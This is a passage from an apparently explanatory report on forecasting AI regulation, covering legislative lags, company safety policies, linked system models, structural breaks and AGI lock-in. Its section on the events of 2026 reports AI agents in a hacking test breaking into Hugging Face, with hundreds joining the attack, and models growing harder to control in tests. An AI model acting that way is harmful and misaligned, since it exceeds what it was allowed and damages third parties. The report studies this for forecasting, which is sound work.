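The average is also too low because it includes only disasters that led to a law. Suppose three other disasters had each gone ten years without producing one. If we count their waiting time too, as the earlier method did for organisations that still exist, there are three laws in 406 months (9 + 11 + 26 + 360), or about one for every 11 years of waiting after a disaster. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many disasters that led to no law the researcher finds.

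The length of a lag also depends on where the count starts. Congress was already working on drug legislation before both medical disasters, so the disasters probably sped up its passage. The 1958 aviation law took 55 years if the count starts at the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. Lags from older industries are better evidence that a disaster can break a deadlock than of when it will.

### Company policies change faster than laws

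Companies also write their own safety policies, which typically describe the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will adopt if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

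The pledge lasted 29 months, and removing it required no vote, veto or court case. A 2023 forecast that leading developers would still be bound by their own pause pledges in 2040 would have relied on rules they could cancel at any time. The new condition also makes Anthropic's conduct depend on how close its rivals are, which is hard to forecast even a year ahead.

Laws now refer to companies' own safety policies, so the laws and the policies can't be forecast independently. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they may change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to have a framework could therefore remain in force until 2040 while the frameworks themselves become much weaker or much stricter. Forecasters need one question about the duty and another about what the largest companies' frameworks promise.

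Changes in company practice may also help predict changes in law. Twenty companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and California made such frameworks compulsory 16 months later. If legislators mainly write existing practice into law, weaker company promises would lead to weaker laws. The White House accord includes an external auditor, which suggests stronger laws, because companies that accept one voluntarily will find it harder to call Illinois's audits unworkable.

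### Will duties accumulate or loosen?

Some forecasters expect duties to accumulate gradually, as they did for drugs and aircraft. Others expect governments to loosen their rules to avoid losing AI companies or falling behind rivals. The record partly supports both views.

Twelve rows of the first table are binding duties: Executive Order 14110, the four parts of the EU AI Act, the four state laws and the three Chinese measures. The number in force has grown from none in June 2023 to six now, but lawmakers or presidents have changed six of the twelve since adoption. Five of those changes delayed, narrowed or ended the duty, and only the sixth, the new EU ban, made the rules stricter. Of the six unchanged duties, three are Chinese and one, in Illinois, is five months old.

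So far, governments have added new duties and then trimmed them. In a simple model where governments add *a* duties each year and remove a share *d* of the existing ones, the total moves towards *a* ÷ *d*. Suppose there are ten duties now and governments add three a year. If they remove 10% a year, there will be about 25 duties after 14 years, on the way to 30. If they remove 25% a year, there will be only about 12, with hardly any growth after that. So forecasters who agree on how fast governments add duties can still expect very different totals. Three years of data are too few to establish the rate of removal, particularly as one president and one EU amendment account for three of the five weakening changes.

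States have mostly copied one another's frontier safety laws, and Illinois went further than the states it copied. If competition between governments had caused the loosening, we would expect states to offer weaker laws instead to attract developers. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. This supports the case for accumulation, but only for duties that large companies can easily accept. Colorado's retreat on discrimination rules, which would have imposed costs on many more businesses, fits the case for loosening better.

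The next few start dates will test both views. New York's law and Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules begin on 1 January 2027. Starting on time would be weak evidence, because New York's law closely resembles one that developers already follow in California, and Illinois's more demanding duties come a year later. The EU's high-risk duties, which begin on 2 December 2027, and Illinois's audits, which begin on 1 January 2028, are better tests because both impose costs that companies have resisted. If both start on time and in full, a forecaster should lower the assumed rate of removal. If lawmakers delay them again, Colorado's act will look like a better guide than California's to what happens to costly AI duties.

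## How can technology, economics and politics be modelled together?

The projections so far have treated chips, compute thresholds and laws separately. In the example of the tenfold compute gap, export controls stayed the same for years while the lagging side caught up. The US government would probably respond long before the gap closed, and its response would change how fast each side's compute grew. Researchers try to compute such responses with a linked system model. They divide the subject into modules, each a set of equations for one part of the world, and use each module's results as inputs to the others.

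| Module | Example of what it tracks | What changes it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Working AI chips | Purchases, retirements, export controls | AI ability |
| AI ability | Share of tasks that AI can do | Training compute, better methods | Economy, harm |
| Economy | Output and capital | Investment, automation | Spending on chips |
| Harm and public concern | Share of voters who want stricter rules | Accidents, fading memories | Policy |
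| Policy | Strictness of the rules | New laws, repeals | Chips, AI ability, harm |

The modules usually run in one-year steps. The compute module calculates how many chips are running, and the ability module uses that number to update what AI systems can do. The other modules follow in turn, ending with the policy module, which sets the rules for the next year.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

Many linked models use system dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. In these models, a stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of working chips in a country. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock or reduces it, such as deliveries or retirements per year. Suppose a country has 1 million chips, receives 400,000 a year and retires a fifth of its stock each year. It will have 1.2 million chips after one year and approach 2 million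 in the long run, when retirements equal deliveries. If an export control halved deliveries from the start, they would only replace retired chips, and the stock would stay at 1 million.

Feedback occurs when a change in one variable affects others that in turn affect the first. In a reinforcing loop, the original change grows. For example, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. A balancing loop works against the original change, as when accidents lead to stricter rules, which reduce accidents. Delays can make a balancing loop overshoot. If a law takes two years to come into force, accidents may continue in the meantime and prompt legislators to add rules that they later regard as excessive.

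Policy is exogenous if the user sets it, and endogenous if the model computes it from other variables. Most climate models use exogenous policy. As the newsletter Volts explains, modellers feed in a level of policy and the model calculates the effects, so cheaper technology in the model can't shift public opinion and lead to new laws. Most models of AI have the same limitation.

### A diagram of national AI power

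*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) tries to include governments' decisions in a model of AI. It defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The model starts with a single cabinet of servers, which needs chips, electricity and cooling water. Cabinets fill data centres, whose combined computing speed gives the national total. Training new AI models also requires data and skilled workers.

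Clancy and Naugle treat compute as both a flow, the operations a machine performs per second, and a stock, the operations it has completed. They measure sovereignty partly as the share of a nation's total computing speed that it controls. A country that used 2 units of computing speed and controlled 1.5 of them would score 0.75 on this measure. They treat national power as depending on total computing speed and on how many frontier models the country has, counted for the latest generation, the last three generations and all generations.

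The main loop is what system dynamics researchers call "growth and underinvestment". Growing demand causes a shortage of chips, water or electricity, which prompts investment. If the new capacity arrives in time, growth continues until it creates the next shortage; otherwise, growth stalls. Capacity for each input takes a different amount of time to build, so a country with plenty of chips can still run out of electricity. The effect of chip controls therefore depends on which input is in shortest supply, because restricting chips will do little to a country that can't power the ones it has.

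A second loop describes an arms race. When one country's AI power looks threatening to a rival, the rival invests more, and that investment looks threatening to the first country. Either side can also damage the other's resources, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's attack of 1 March 2026 on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates as an example. Export controls would fit into the same part of the model, as a way to deny a rival chips.

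So far the model is only a causal loop diagram. It shows which variables affect each other, and often in which direction, but has no equations. Clancy and Naugle drew the paper's S-shaped growth curves as hypotheses and left simulation to future work. Policy is endogenous in that shortages and threats prompt governments to act, but the model doesn't specify which measures they would choose. Clancy and Naugle also describe no loop from accidents to safety law. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about chip controls than about the EU's AI Act.

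### What do the quantitative models leave out?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has the equations that the sovereignty model lacks. Its three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes hardware and algorithms more efficient. More effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the gain goes back into AI investment.

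The equation for the stock of computing hardware, Q, shows how one module feeds another:

dQ/dt = I × H − δQ

Here I is investment in hardware after allowing for the extra cost of expanding quickly, H is the computing speed each dollar buys, and δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year. The economic module supplies I, and research spending raises H.

Users of GATE, the "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model", set policy from outside the model. They can cap the size of training runs, tax hardware or subsidise research, and then see how automation and growth change. These policies don't respond to events, whereas a real government might tighten a cap after an accident or loosen it in a recession. GATE also has no competing governments or companies. A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. GATE can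 therefore project how a given rule would affect the economy, but not whether any government would adopt it.

International Futures, run by the Pardee Center at the University of Denver, has much broader coverage. According to the Center's *IFs Methodology*, it simulates 188 countries in yearly steps to 2100 and beyond, and "does not predict a single future". *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017) added AI to the model. It scored six narrow technologies, such as computer vision and machine reasoning, and let each score grow at its own rate. General AI becomes available when all six scores approach 10, which happens between 2040 and 2050 in the central forecast. The growth rates were set before ChatGPT, so these dates are now mainly of historical interest. The paper left AI's effects on the economy and labour to later research.

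The International Futures model calculates some aspects of government, which the Pardee Center's *Governance Flow Charts* lists as security (the risk of internal war), capacity (raising revenue and spending it well) and inclusiveness (democracy and the position of women). These affect economic development and also depend on it. But a country with a high score for capacity could have strict AI laws or none. Users introduce specific policies by changing the model's parameters, as *Policy*, part of the IAMC's documentation on such models, explains. The central forecast, called the Current Path, is a projection in the sense used earlier, because it continues current policy choices and assumes no "seismic policy changes". Recent AI policy would already have violated that assumption several times.

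International Futures also calculates each year's results without accounting for expectations about later years. Chip buyers who expect an export ban may order early, so a model in which nobody anticipates policy would miss the rush before the ban and the slump after it.

### Policy inside a climate model

*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse et al., *Nature*, 2022) presents a model that computes climate policy from public opinion, technology and the climate itself. The researchers identified eight feedbacks at a workshop and in research from psychology, law, economics and other fields, and built them into the model's six components.

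The cognition component turns changes in the weather into evidence that people notice. The opinion component divides the population into supporters, opponents and neutrals on climate policy, and moves people between these groups. The policy component tracks a single quantity, a carbon price that rises or falls with opinion. The emissions component calculates how much that price cuts emissions, and the climate component turns emissions into warming, which affects the weather people notice. The sixth component covers personal choices such as installing solar panels.

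Moore and colleagues also include reasons why policy doesn't simply follow opinion. One parameter, status quo bias, sets how large a majority must be before policy changes. Another represents the effect of past policy on organised interests. A subsidy for wind power, for example, may create companies that lobby to keep it, or provoke coal companies to lobby against any further change. The parameter's value determines which effect occurs in the model.

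They ran the model 100,000 times with different parameter values, simulating 2020 to 2100 each time, and used a statistical method to group the results into five clusters.

| Cluster | What happens | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | Emissions peak in the 2030s, then fall steeply | 48.4% | 2.3 °C |
| Aggressive action | Support spreads quickly and clean technology works well | 28.2% | 1.8 °C |
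| Technical challenges | Clean technology stays expensive and ineffective | 18.0% | 3.0 °C |
| Delayed recognition | Opinion changes slowly; policy gradually tightens after 2040 | 3.6% | 3.1 °C |
| Little and late | Opinion stays divided; institutions delay policy until after 2080 | 1.8% | 3.6 °C |

The modal path and the technical challenges cluster have the same policy over time, but their warming differs by 0.7 °C because the same carbon price cuts emissions much less when clean technology is poor. A forecast of AI regulation could similarly be right about a law's content but wrong about its effect, for instance if better algorithms made the law's compute threshold easy to avoid.

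Moore and colleagues used historical data to narrow the likely values of 11 parameters. They drew values for another 11 at random from fixed ranges, nearly always treating every value in a range as equally likely. Different ranges would produce different shares, so the shares are not straightforward probabilities. The 48.4% is how often the model produced a modal path under those assumptions. Anyone using it as a forecast would have to argue that the ranges and the equations are right.

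### How did they test it?

Moore and colleagues used hindcasting, which means running a model over past years and comparing its results with what happened. They took opinion surveys and carbon prices from nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020, ran the relevant components 20,000 times, and gave more weight to parameter values that reproduced the data well. For the effect of policy on emissions, they used an earlier study's estimate that Sweden's carbon tax had cut emissions by 12.5% in 2005.

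Eight years of data from nine countries suggested that people mostly mix with those who agree with them and change their minds slowly. The data were much less informative about how policy responds, although they gave some evidence of status quo bias. This is discouraging for forecasters of AI governance, because policy is the part of the model that matters most to them.

The researchers also removed one year of data at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing year. The average error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for the share of people who were not supporters. For every missing year except 2020, the model was also fitted to data from later years, which made the test easier than forecasting. A good result is evidence that the model can follow gradual change over a few years, but hardly any evidence about sudden change over eighty years.

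Moore and colleagues also report a "perhaps remarkable" similarity between the modal path and another study's estimates of where current policies would lead. On the modal path, fossil fuels emit 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050, which is within the other study's range of 23 to 40 billion. In 2030 they emit 38 billion tonnes, which is above the other study's range of 30 to 36 billion.

An AI version of this model would be harder to fit, because governments publish carbon prices, but counts of AI laws don't show how strict the laws are. Some of the feedbacks may carry over, though nobody has shown that they do. For example, Illinois's audit requirement could create a profession of AI auditors who lobby to keep the requirement. In Moore and colleagues' model, people also judge the weather against the past eight years, so warming gradually comes to seem normal. The public might get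 used to AI-run cyberattacks in the same way.

### A toy model of strictness

A very simple invented model shows why a short policy record causes so much trouble. Let S be the strictness of AI rules, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest imaginable). Each year, governments close a share r of the remaining distance to 1 and remove a share d of the strictness that already exists:

next year's S = S + r(1 − S) − dS

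Suppose S is now 0.10. One forecaster believes governments rarely repeal rules, so she sets r at 0.10 and d at 0.05. Her forecast for next year's strictness is 0.10 + 0.09 − 0.005, or 0.185. Another forecaster thinks governments add rules slightly faster but remove them much faster, so he sets r at 0.12 and d at 0.23. He gets 0.10 + 0.108 − 0.023, which is also 0.185.

Strictness stops changing when additions equal removals, which happens at S = r ÷ (r + d). The two forecasts give the same strictness after one year but eventually settle at very different levels.

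| Year | Rare repeal (r = 0.10, d = 0.05) | Frequent repeal (r = 0.12, d = 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Long run | 0.67 | 0.34 |

If researchers could measure strictness only to within 0.05, they might not be able to tell which forecaster was right until the fifth year. Many other pairs of r and d fit the first year equally well. With r at about 0.094 and no repeal, strictness would eventually reach 1, but with r at 0.15 and d at 0.50, it would settle at 0.23.

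The repeal rate, d, largely determines the long-run result but barely affects the early data, because there are few rules to repeal at the start. When S is 0.10, the formula multiplies the adoption rate, r, by 0.9 but d by only 0.1, so even frequent repeal removes very little.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by recording additions and removals separately. In the first year, the second forecaster expects governments to remove 0.023 of strictness, more than four times as much as the first forecaster expects. She also expects them to add more, so the total is the same. Even a short record of repeals and delays, like the one for safety laws since 2023, is therefore more useful for this purpose than a yearly total.

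GATE has an optional feature that deals with a similar problem in technology. Its planner considers several possible relations between compute and automation. They are identical at first, but in all except one, automation levels off before AI can do every task. The planner can rule out a relation only after compute passes the point where that relation diverges from the true one.

### How do errors pass between modules?

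A module's errors become part of the next module's inputs. Suppose a model estimates chips, AI ability, harm and public concern in turn, with each result proportional to the one before, and each step is too high by a factor of 1.5. The final estimate is then about five times too high (1.5^4). If errors of this size were independent, they would tend to partly cancel, and the typical combined error would be a factor of about 2.25. But modules often share assumptions. If the ability and harm modules both rely on the same optimistic view of AI agents, their errors will be in the same direction.

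Errors in an assumed growth rate compound over time. For the compute needed to train leading models, Clancy and Naugle list one estimate of 1.35-fold growth a year and another of 2.4-fold to 3-fold. After ten years, the first implies about 20 times as much compute, and the second about 6,300 to 59,000 times as much. A policy module that responded to the amount of compute would get very different inputs from these estimates.

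An unclear definition can cause as large an error as a wrong number. Clancy and Naugle assume a 10% difference between the computing power that chips produce in theory and what they deliver. If this means that chips lose 10%, 0.4 units become 0.36. If it means that they deliver only 10%, 0.4 units become 0.04. The worked example gives 0.4 both before and after the adjustment, which fits neither reading exactly, so a programmer who turned the diagram into a simulation could make a ninefold error at this step.

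The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that estimates of AI's effect on productivity range from modest to transformative, which could lead to markedly different growth paths. If the economic module of a linked model is wrong about growth, the model will also be wrong about how much money is available for chips and, a few years later, about AI ability and harm.

Feedback can reduce an error as well as spread it. Suppose the harm module's estimate is twice the true harm, and this doubles r in the toy model. With rare repeal, long-run strictness rises from 0.67 to 0.80, an increase of only a fifth. With frequent repeal, it rises by about half, from 0.34 to 0.51. The same error therefore matters more when governments often repeal their rules.

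### What can sensitivity analysis and back-testing check?

Sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's inputs to see how much its results change, can show which inputs are worth measuring better. Moore and colleagues found that the spread of opinion, the responsiveness of political institutions and the effectiveness of technology explained much of the variation between runs. Personal choices such as buying solar panels rarely distinguished one cluster of runs from another.

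The result depends on how far the researcher changes the inputs. In the toy model with rare repeal, raising or lowering r and d by 10% gives a narrow range of long-run strictness, from 0.62 to 0.71. The other forecaster's 0.34 fits the first year just as well, but a researcher who tried only 10% changes would miss it because it requires a repeal rate more than four times as high.

Sensitivity analysis also can't reveal a feedback that the model leaves out. Suppose that once strictness passes 0.5, auditors and compliant companies become strong enough to protect the rules, and the annual repeal rate drops from 30% to 5%. If r is 0.10, strictness starting at 0.45 falls towards 0.25, while strictness starting at 0.55 rises towards 0.67. An accident that briefly pushed strictness from 0.45 to 0.55 would change the rules permanently. No choice of fixed r and d in the original model can produce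 this result. Epoch AI likewise acknowledges that testing different parameter values in GATE can't fully make up for simplifications in the model's structure.

Back-testing, of which hindcasting is one form, compares a model with past outcomes that the researcher did not use to build it. It works best on modules with long records, such as chip performance, which has decades of data. Clancy and Naugle compared their calculated training times for AI models with the times that developers reported, and their results were between 0.69 and 1.76 times the reported figures. That is a reasonable check of their compute arithmetic, but it does not test whether governments respond to threats as the arms-race loop assumes.

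A policy module for AI would have about four years of data on chip controls and three on safety law. A researcher could fit it to events up to the end of 2024 and check whether it predicted the reversals of 2025, but anyone building a model now knows about those reversals and would probably include whatever seems to explain them. A fairer test would be to publish predictions before the outcome is known, for example on whether the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Even a model that passed could fail later if the relationships it assumes changed.

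### Is the structure worth having if the numbers are wrong?

Clancy and Naugle expect many of their numbers to be out of date by publication, but they think the relations between cabinets, data centres and national power will hold for longer. The Pardee Center similarly argues that transparent models let people see the assumptions and test scenarios. On this view, a linked model can be useful even if nobody trusts its predictions of when a treaty will be agreed or how strict regulation will be in 2040.

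Sharing a linked model can help people locate a disagreement. Huang and the supporters of chip controls disagree about how strongly US restrictions increase Chinese production. That dispute concerns a single connection in the model, and researchers can test how much the result depends on it. A model also exposes inconsistent forecasts. If participants in the 2023 workshop had entered their estimates for accidents and compute limits into even a simple model, they would have seen that the two conflicted and could have corrected one.

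But structure can be wrong too, and a diagram with many loops can seem to explain almost anything. Researchers could attribute a faster chip race to the arms-race loop or a slower one to the shortage of electricity, so the diagram rules out very little unless they specify how strong each loop is. The result also depends on what the diagram includes. Clancy and Naugle leave out advances in lithography and more efficient training methods, although both could determine how long chip controls and compute thresholds work.

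The argument for building connections into a model is strongest where those connections are physical. Chips will still need electricity in 2040, and a country will still need years to build power stations. Political connections are less certain. An accident may lead to stricter rules under one government and none under the next, and Moore and colleagues couldn't settle in advance whether new policy creates more supporters or more opponents. The best use of a linked model is therefore to work out what would follow from each possibility and which data would distinguish them. The share of runs that produce an outcome should count as its probability only after the model's policy module has correctly predicted several results that its builders didn't know.

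## What happens to a forecast when the system it describes changes?

A model that has correctly predicted several policy decisions can still fail later if the relationships it describes change. Economists call a lasting change of this kind a structural break. An institution can also fail, either by collapsing or by keeping its name but no longer doing its work. People use "breakdown" for both structural breaks and institutional failures, but either can happen without the other.

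A statistical relation used in a forecast can break even when the rules stay in place. The US licence requirement for advanced AI chips has never lapsed, but shipments to China became a poor guide to the compute Chinese companies could use once those companies began renting chips abroad. By contrast, President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the duty to report large training runs, but Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the compute used in those runs was growing hardly changed, so forecasters could keep using the same trend even though they had lost a source of data.

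### Why do shifts in level do so much damage?

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that forecasts fail mainly because the average level of a variable shifts. As long as the world stays stable, a model that leaves out important causes usually does no worse than it did in the past. For example, a forecaster might know only that a regulator receives about ten reports of AI incidents a month. While that average holds, some of her forecasts will be too high and others too low, by about as much as before. If the average jumps to 16, her forecasts will be too low by about six on average until she changes her estimate.

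A forecaster who understands the system better may still be wrong when it changes. Many economic models assume that a variable moves back towards its normal level after a disturbance. Her model might treat ten reports as normal and assume that half of any gap closes each month. If reports rise to 16 and stay there, it will forecast 13 every month.

A break can also leave some variables predictable. UK output fell by about 6% in the recession of 2008–09, and standard models made large errors in forecasting growth, but similar models still forecast unemployment well. Unemployment had long depended on the gap between real interest rates and growth, and both fell, so the two shifts probably cancelled out. Similarly, AI accidents could become much more common without any change in how often Congress passes laws.

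If a break has a 10% chance each year, a model that assumes no break has only a 12% chance (0.9^20) of still applying after 20 years. Suppose this model gives an 80% chance that a rule will survive, and the forecaster would say 50% if a break occurred. Her overall forecast should be 0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 50%, or about 54%. With a 2% annual chance of a break, it would be 70%. Over 20 years, her estimate of how often breaks occur matters more than most details of the model.

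### How do policies cause breaks, and why do they change suddenly?

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another. For example, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even if that forecast is correct under existing rules, a new law requiring a licence for each of these models might lead the developers of 30 to train slightly smaller ones instead, leaving only 51 above the threshold. To avoid this error, a forecaster has to model the developers' choice, including what a licence costs and how much capability developers would lose by training a smaller model.

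Policy often changes in bursts. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that a small group of officials, companies and legislators can control policy on a subject for decades while the public thinks well of the subject or ignores it. Lawmakers can attend to only a few subjects at once, which protects the group's control. When the subject's reputation worsens, critics take the issue to other committees, courts and state governments, and each success attracts more attention.

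Nuclear power in the United States followed this pattern. A close-knit group of supporters ran policy in the 1950s but lost control in the 1970s. The decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, since utilities had placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978.

Studies of government budgets find many tiny changes and far more very large ones than a normal curve would predict. This pattern makes averages misleading. If yearly policy changes followed a normal curve, a change more than four standard deviations from the average would happen about once in 16,000 years.

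AI policy showed some of the same signs in late 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, the next House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Based on Baumgartner and Jones's theory, we would expect such a contest before a large change, but we can't tell from it when the change will come or whether it will.

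### The events of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety.

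Congress was already working on AI before the breach. Roll Call had reported a bipartisan draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on 4 June, five weeks earlier, and they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. By 10 September, three senators from both parties were negotiating another safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people familiar with the talks, who said the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had largely motivated the bill.

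On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control its pace and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Three days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of a law before the midterms had essentially gone. In late September OpenAI paused training again and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

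The companies went further in November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories, because the models had become harder to control in tests. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said no incident had caused the delay and proposed a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

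Congress had not agreed on a bill by 4 December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports to Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence.

### What could a forecaster have said in January?

A forecaster in January 2026 had good reason to expect deadlock in Congress. The Senate had rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither a broad federal override nor a strict federal law looked likely, and neither had passed by early December 2026.

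She could also have roughly estimated the chance of an accident. The 2023 workshop's 80% chance of a "moderate" catastrophe by 2030 implies an annual hazard of about 19%. But she could not have learned from the record that hundreds of agents would attack another AI company, or that OpenAI would then stop some of its own training.

Anthropic's written policy would have misled a forecaster. The company dropped its pledge to pause in February, yet it postponed its next model in November.

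A conditional forecast would have been more useful. Suppose she had put the chance of a serious incident at 20%, and the chance that a leading company would pause training at 30% after an incident and 5% without one. Her overall forecast of a pause would have been 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. In July she could have raised it to 30% at once, without making a new estimate in the middle of a crisis.

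### Which changes have lasted?

| Change | Began | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | August | Ended after two weeks |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Pledged in September | Pilot with four groups since November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic's training delay | November | Continues until at least January |
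| Local limits on data centres | November | Voters passed more than 40 measures |
| Federal law on frontier AI | Drafts since June or earlier | None passed |

The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot is narrower than what Altman promised. OpenAI gives the evaluators the access to models, code and staff that each assessment requires, which is less than employees have. One group, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

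The most definite restrictions came from voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But much of the opposition to data centres is about electricity, water and the environment. A model that linked accidents only to safety law would have failed to predict the measures that passed.

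Nobody can yet tell whether 2026 was a structural break. An unusual latest observation may be a one-off, which a forecaster should ignore, or the start of a new level, which should change her estimate. The release of GPT-6.2 less than two months after OpenAI shelved its predecessor suggests a temporary disturbance. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a lasting change because the company acted without a new incident, but the delay has lasted only days so far.

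### Can a forecast change what it predicts?

People who read a forecast may act on it. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors. A scenario about a race with China could persuade officials to seek an agreement or to race harder. Similarly, if the extra safety work during Anthropic's delay succeeds and its next model behaves well, the warnings that led to the work may look exaggerated.

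Forecasts that affect the outcome they predict are hard to score. Suppose officials do more to prevent an accident when the published risk is higher, so that the true risk is 80% minus the published figure. A forecast of 60% would reduce the risk to 20% and have an expected Brier score of 0.32 (lower is better). A forecast of 40% would leave the risk at 40%, so it would be accurate and have a better expected score of 0.24. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore choose 40% over 60%, even though this would double the chance of an accident.

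A forecaster can allow for changes in policy by publishing conditional forecasts, such as a 60% risk if officials do nothing and a 20% risk if they adopt a named measure. Only one of the two conditions will occur, so the other forecast will remain untested.

### Will advanced AI end today's institutions or preserve them?

Some writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, to be the largest structural break. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that AGI could compress a long period of technological progress into years or decades. If institutions fail partly because technology overtakes them, they would fail much faster during such a period.

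Suppose an institution has a 2% chance of ending with each year's worth of technological change at today's speed. If that speed continues, its chance of lasting 25 calendar years is 60% (0.98^25). If technology moved ten times as fast and the risk per calendar year rose accordingly, the chance would fall to 0.6% (0.98^250).

This argument depends on AI greatly speeding up research and on institutions becoming outdated as technology changes. The first premise has growing support. In November 2026 Exame reported that a mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude, and that two communities of specialists in computer-checked mathematics said they had verified it. Research that needs experiments or factories may speed up much less. The second premise is weaker because wars and political upheavals ended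 many international organisations, while the Universal Postal Union outlived the telegraph and adapted to the internet. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics is a better example of an institution that technology made obsolete.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make institutions last far longer than any in history. They call a feature of society "locked in" once far fewer long-run outcomes remain plausible than before. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules. According to Forethought's summary, a dominant power could prevent this by training an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, giving it control over the military and police, and storing copies of it in several places. Whenever later versions drifted, officials or machines could compare them with the original.

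MacAskill adds that two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems obeyed the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how such systems work internally. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops.

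The argument depends on several premises:

- Developers can make an AGI follow complicated rules reliably.
- Its goals stay the same as it learns and meets new situations.
- No rival, rebellion or disaster can remove it.
- Whoever controls it wants to preserve the institution.

The first premise is false for current systems, as the breach of Hugging Face showed, but it could become true of the much more advanced technology the argument concerns. The economist Robin Hanson disputes the second in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change, and that software decays even though people can copy it perfectly. Officials could restore the original AGI from a stored copy, which answers part of his objection. But even a perfect copy would have to apply old rules to situations its designers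 never imagined, as judges do with old constitutions.

Hanson also doubts that any single power will take over the world unless one AI system improves extremely quickly. MacAskill replies in effect that one country could lock in its own institutions if it kept a stable share of world power. That makes the third premise easier to satisfy, but rivals could still interfere. Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

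The two arguments are compatible, because upheaval could come before a long period of stability. A forecaster might give a 70% chance to ordinary change, 25% to a tenfold acceleration and 5% to the lock-in of a particular AI body. If the body's chances of lasting 25 years in these cases are 60%, 0.6% and 99%, its overall chance is 47%. That figure could be mistaken for ordinary uncertainty, but it combines three very different futures. The 99% applies only if the powerful choose to preserve this particular body, since lock-in of some other system could end it permanently.

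### What can forecasters do about breaks?

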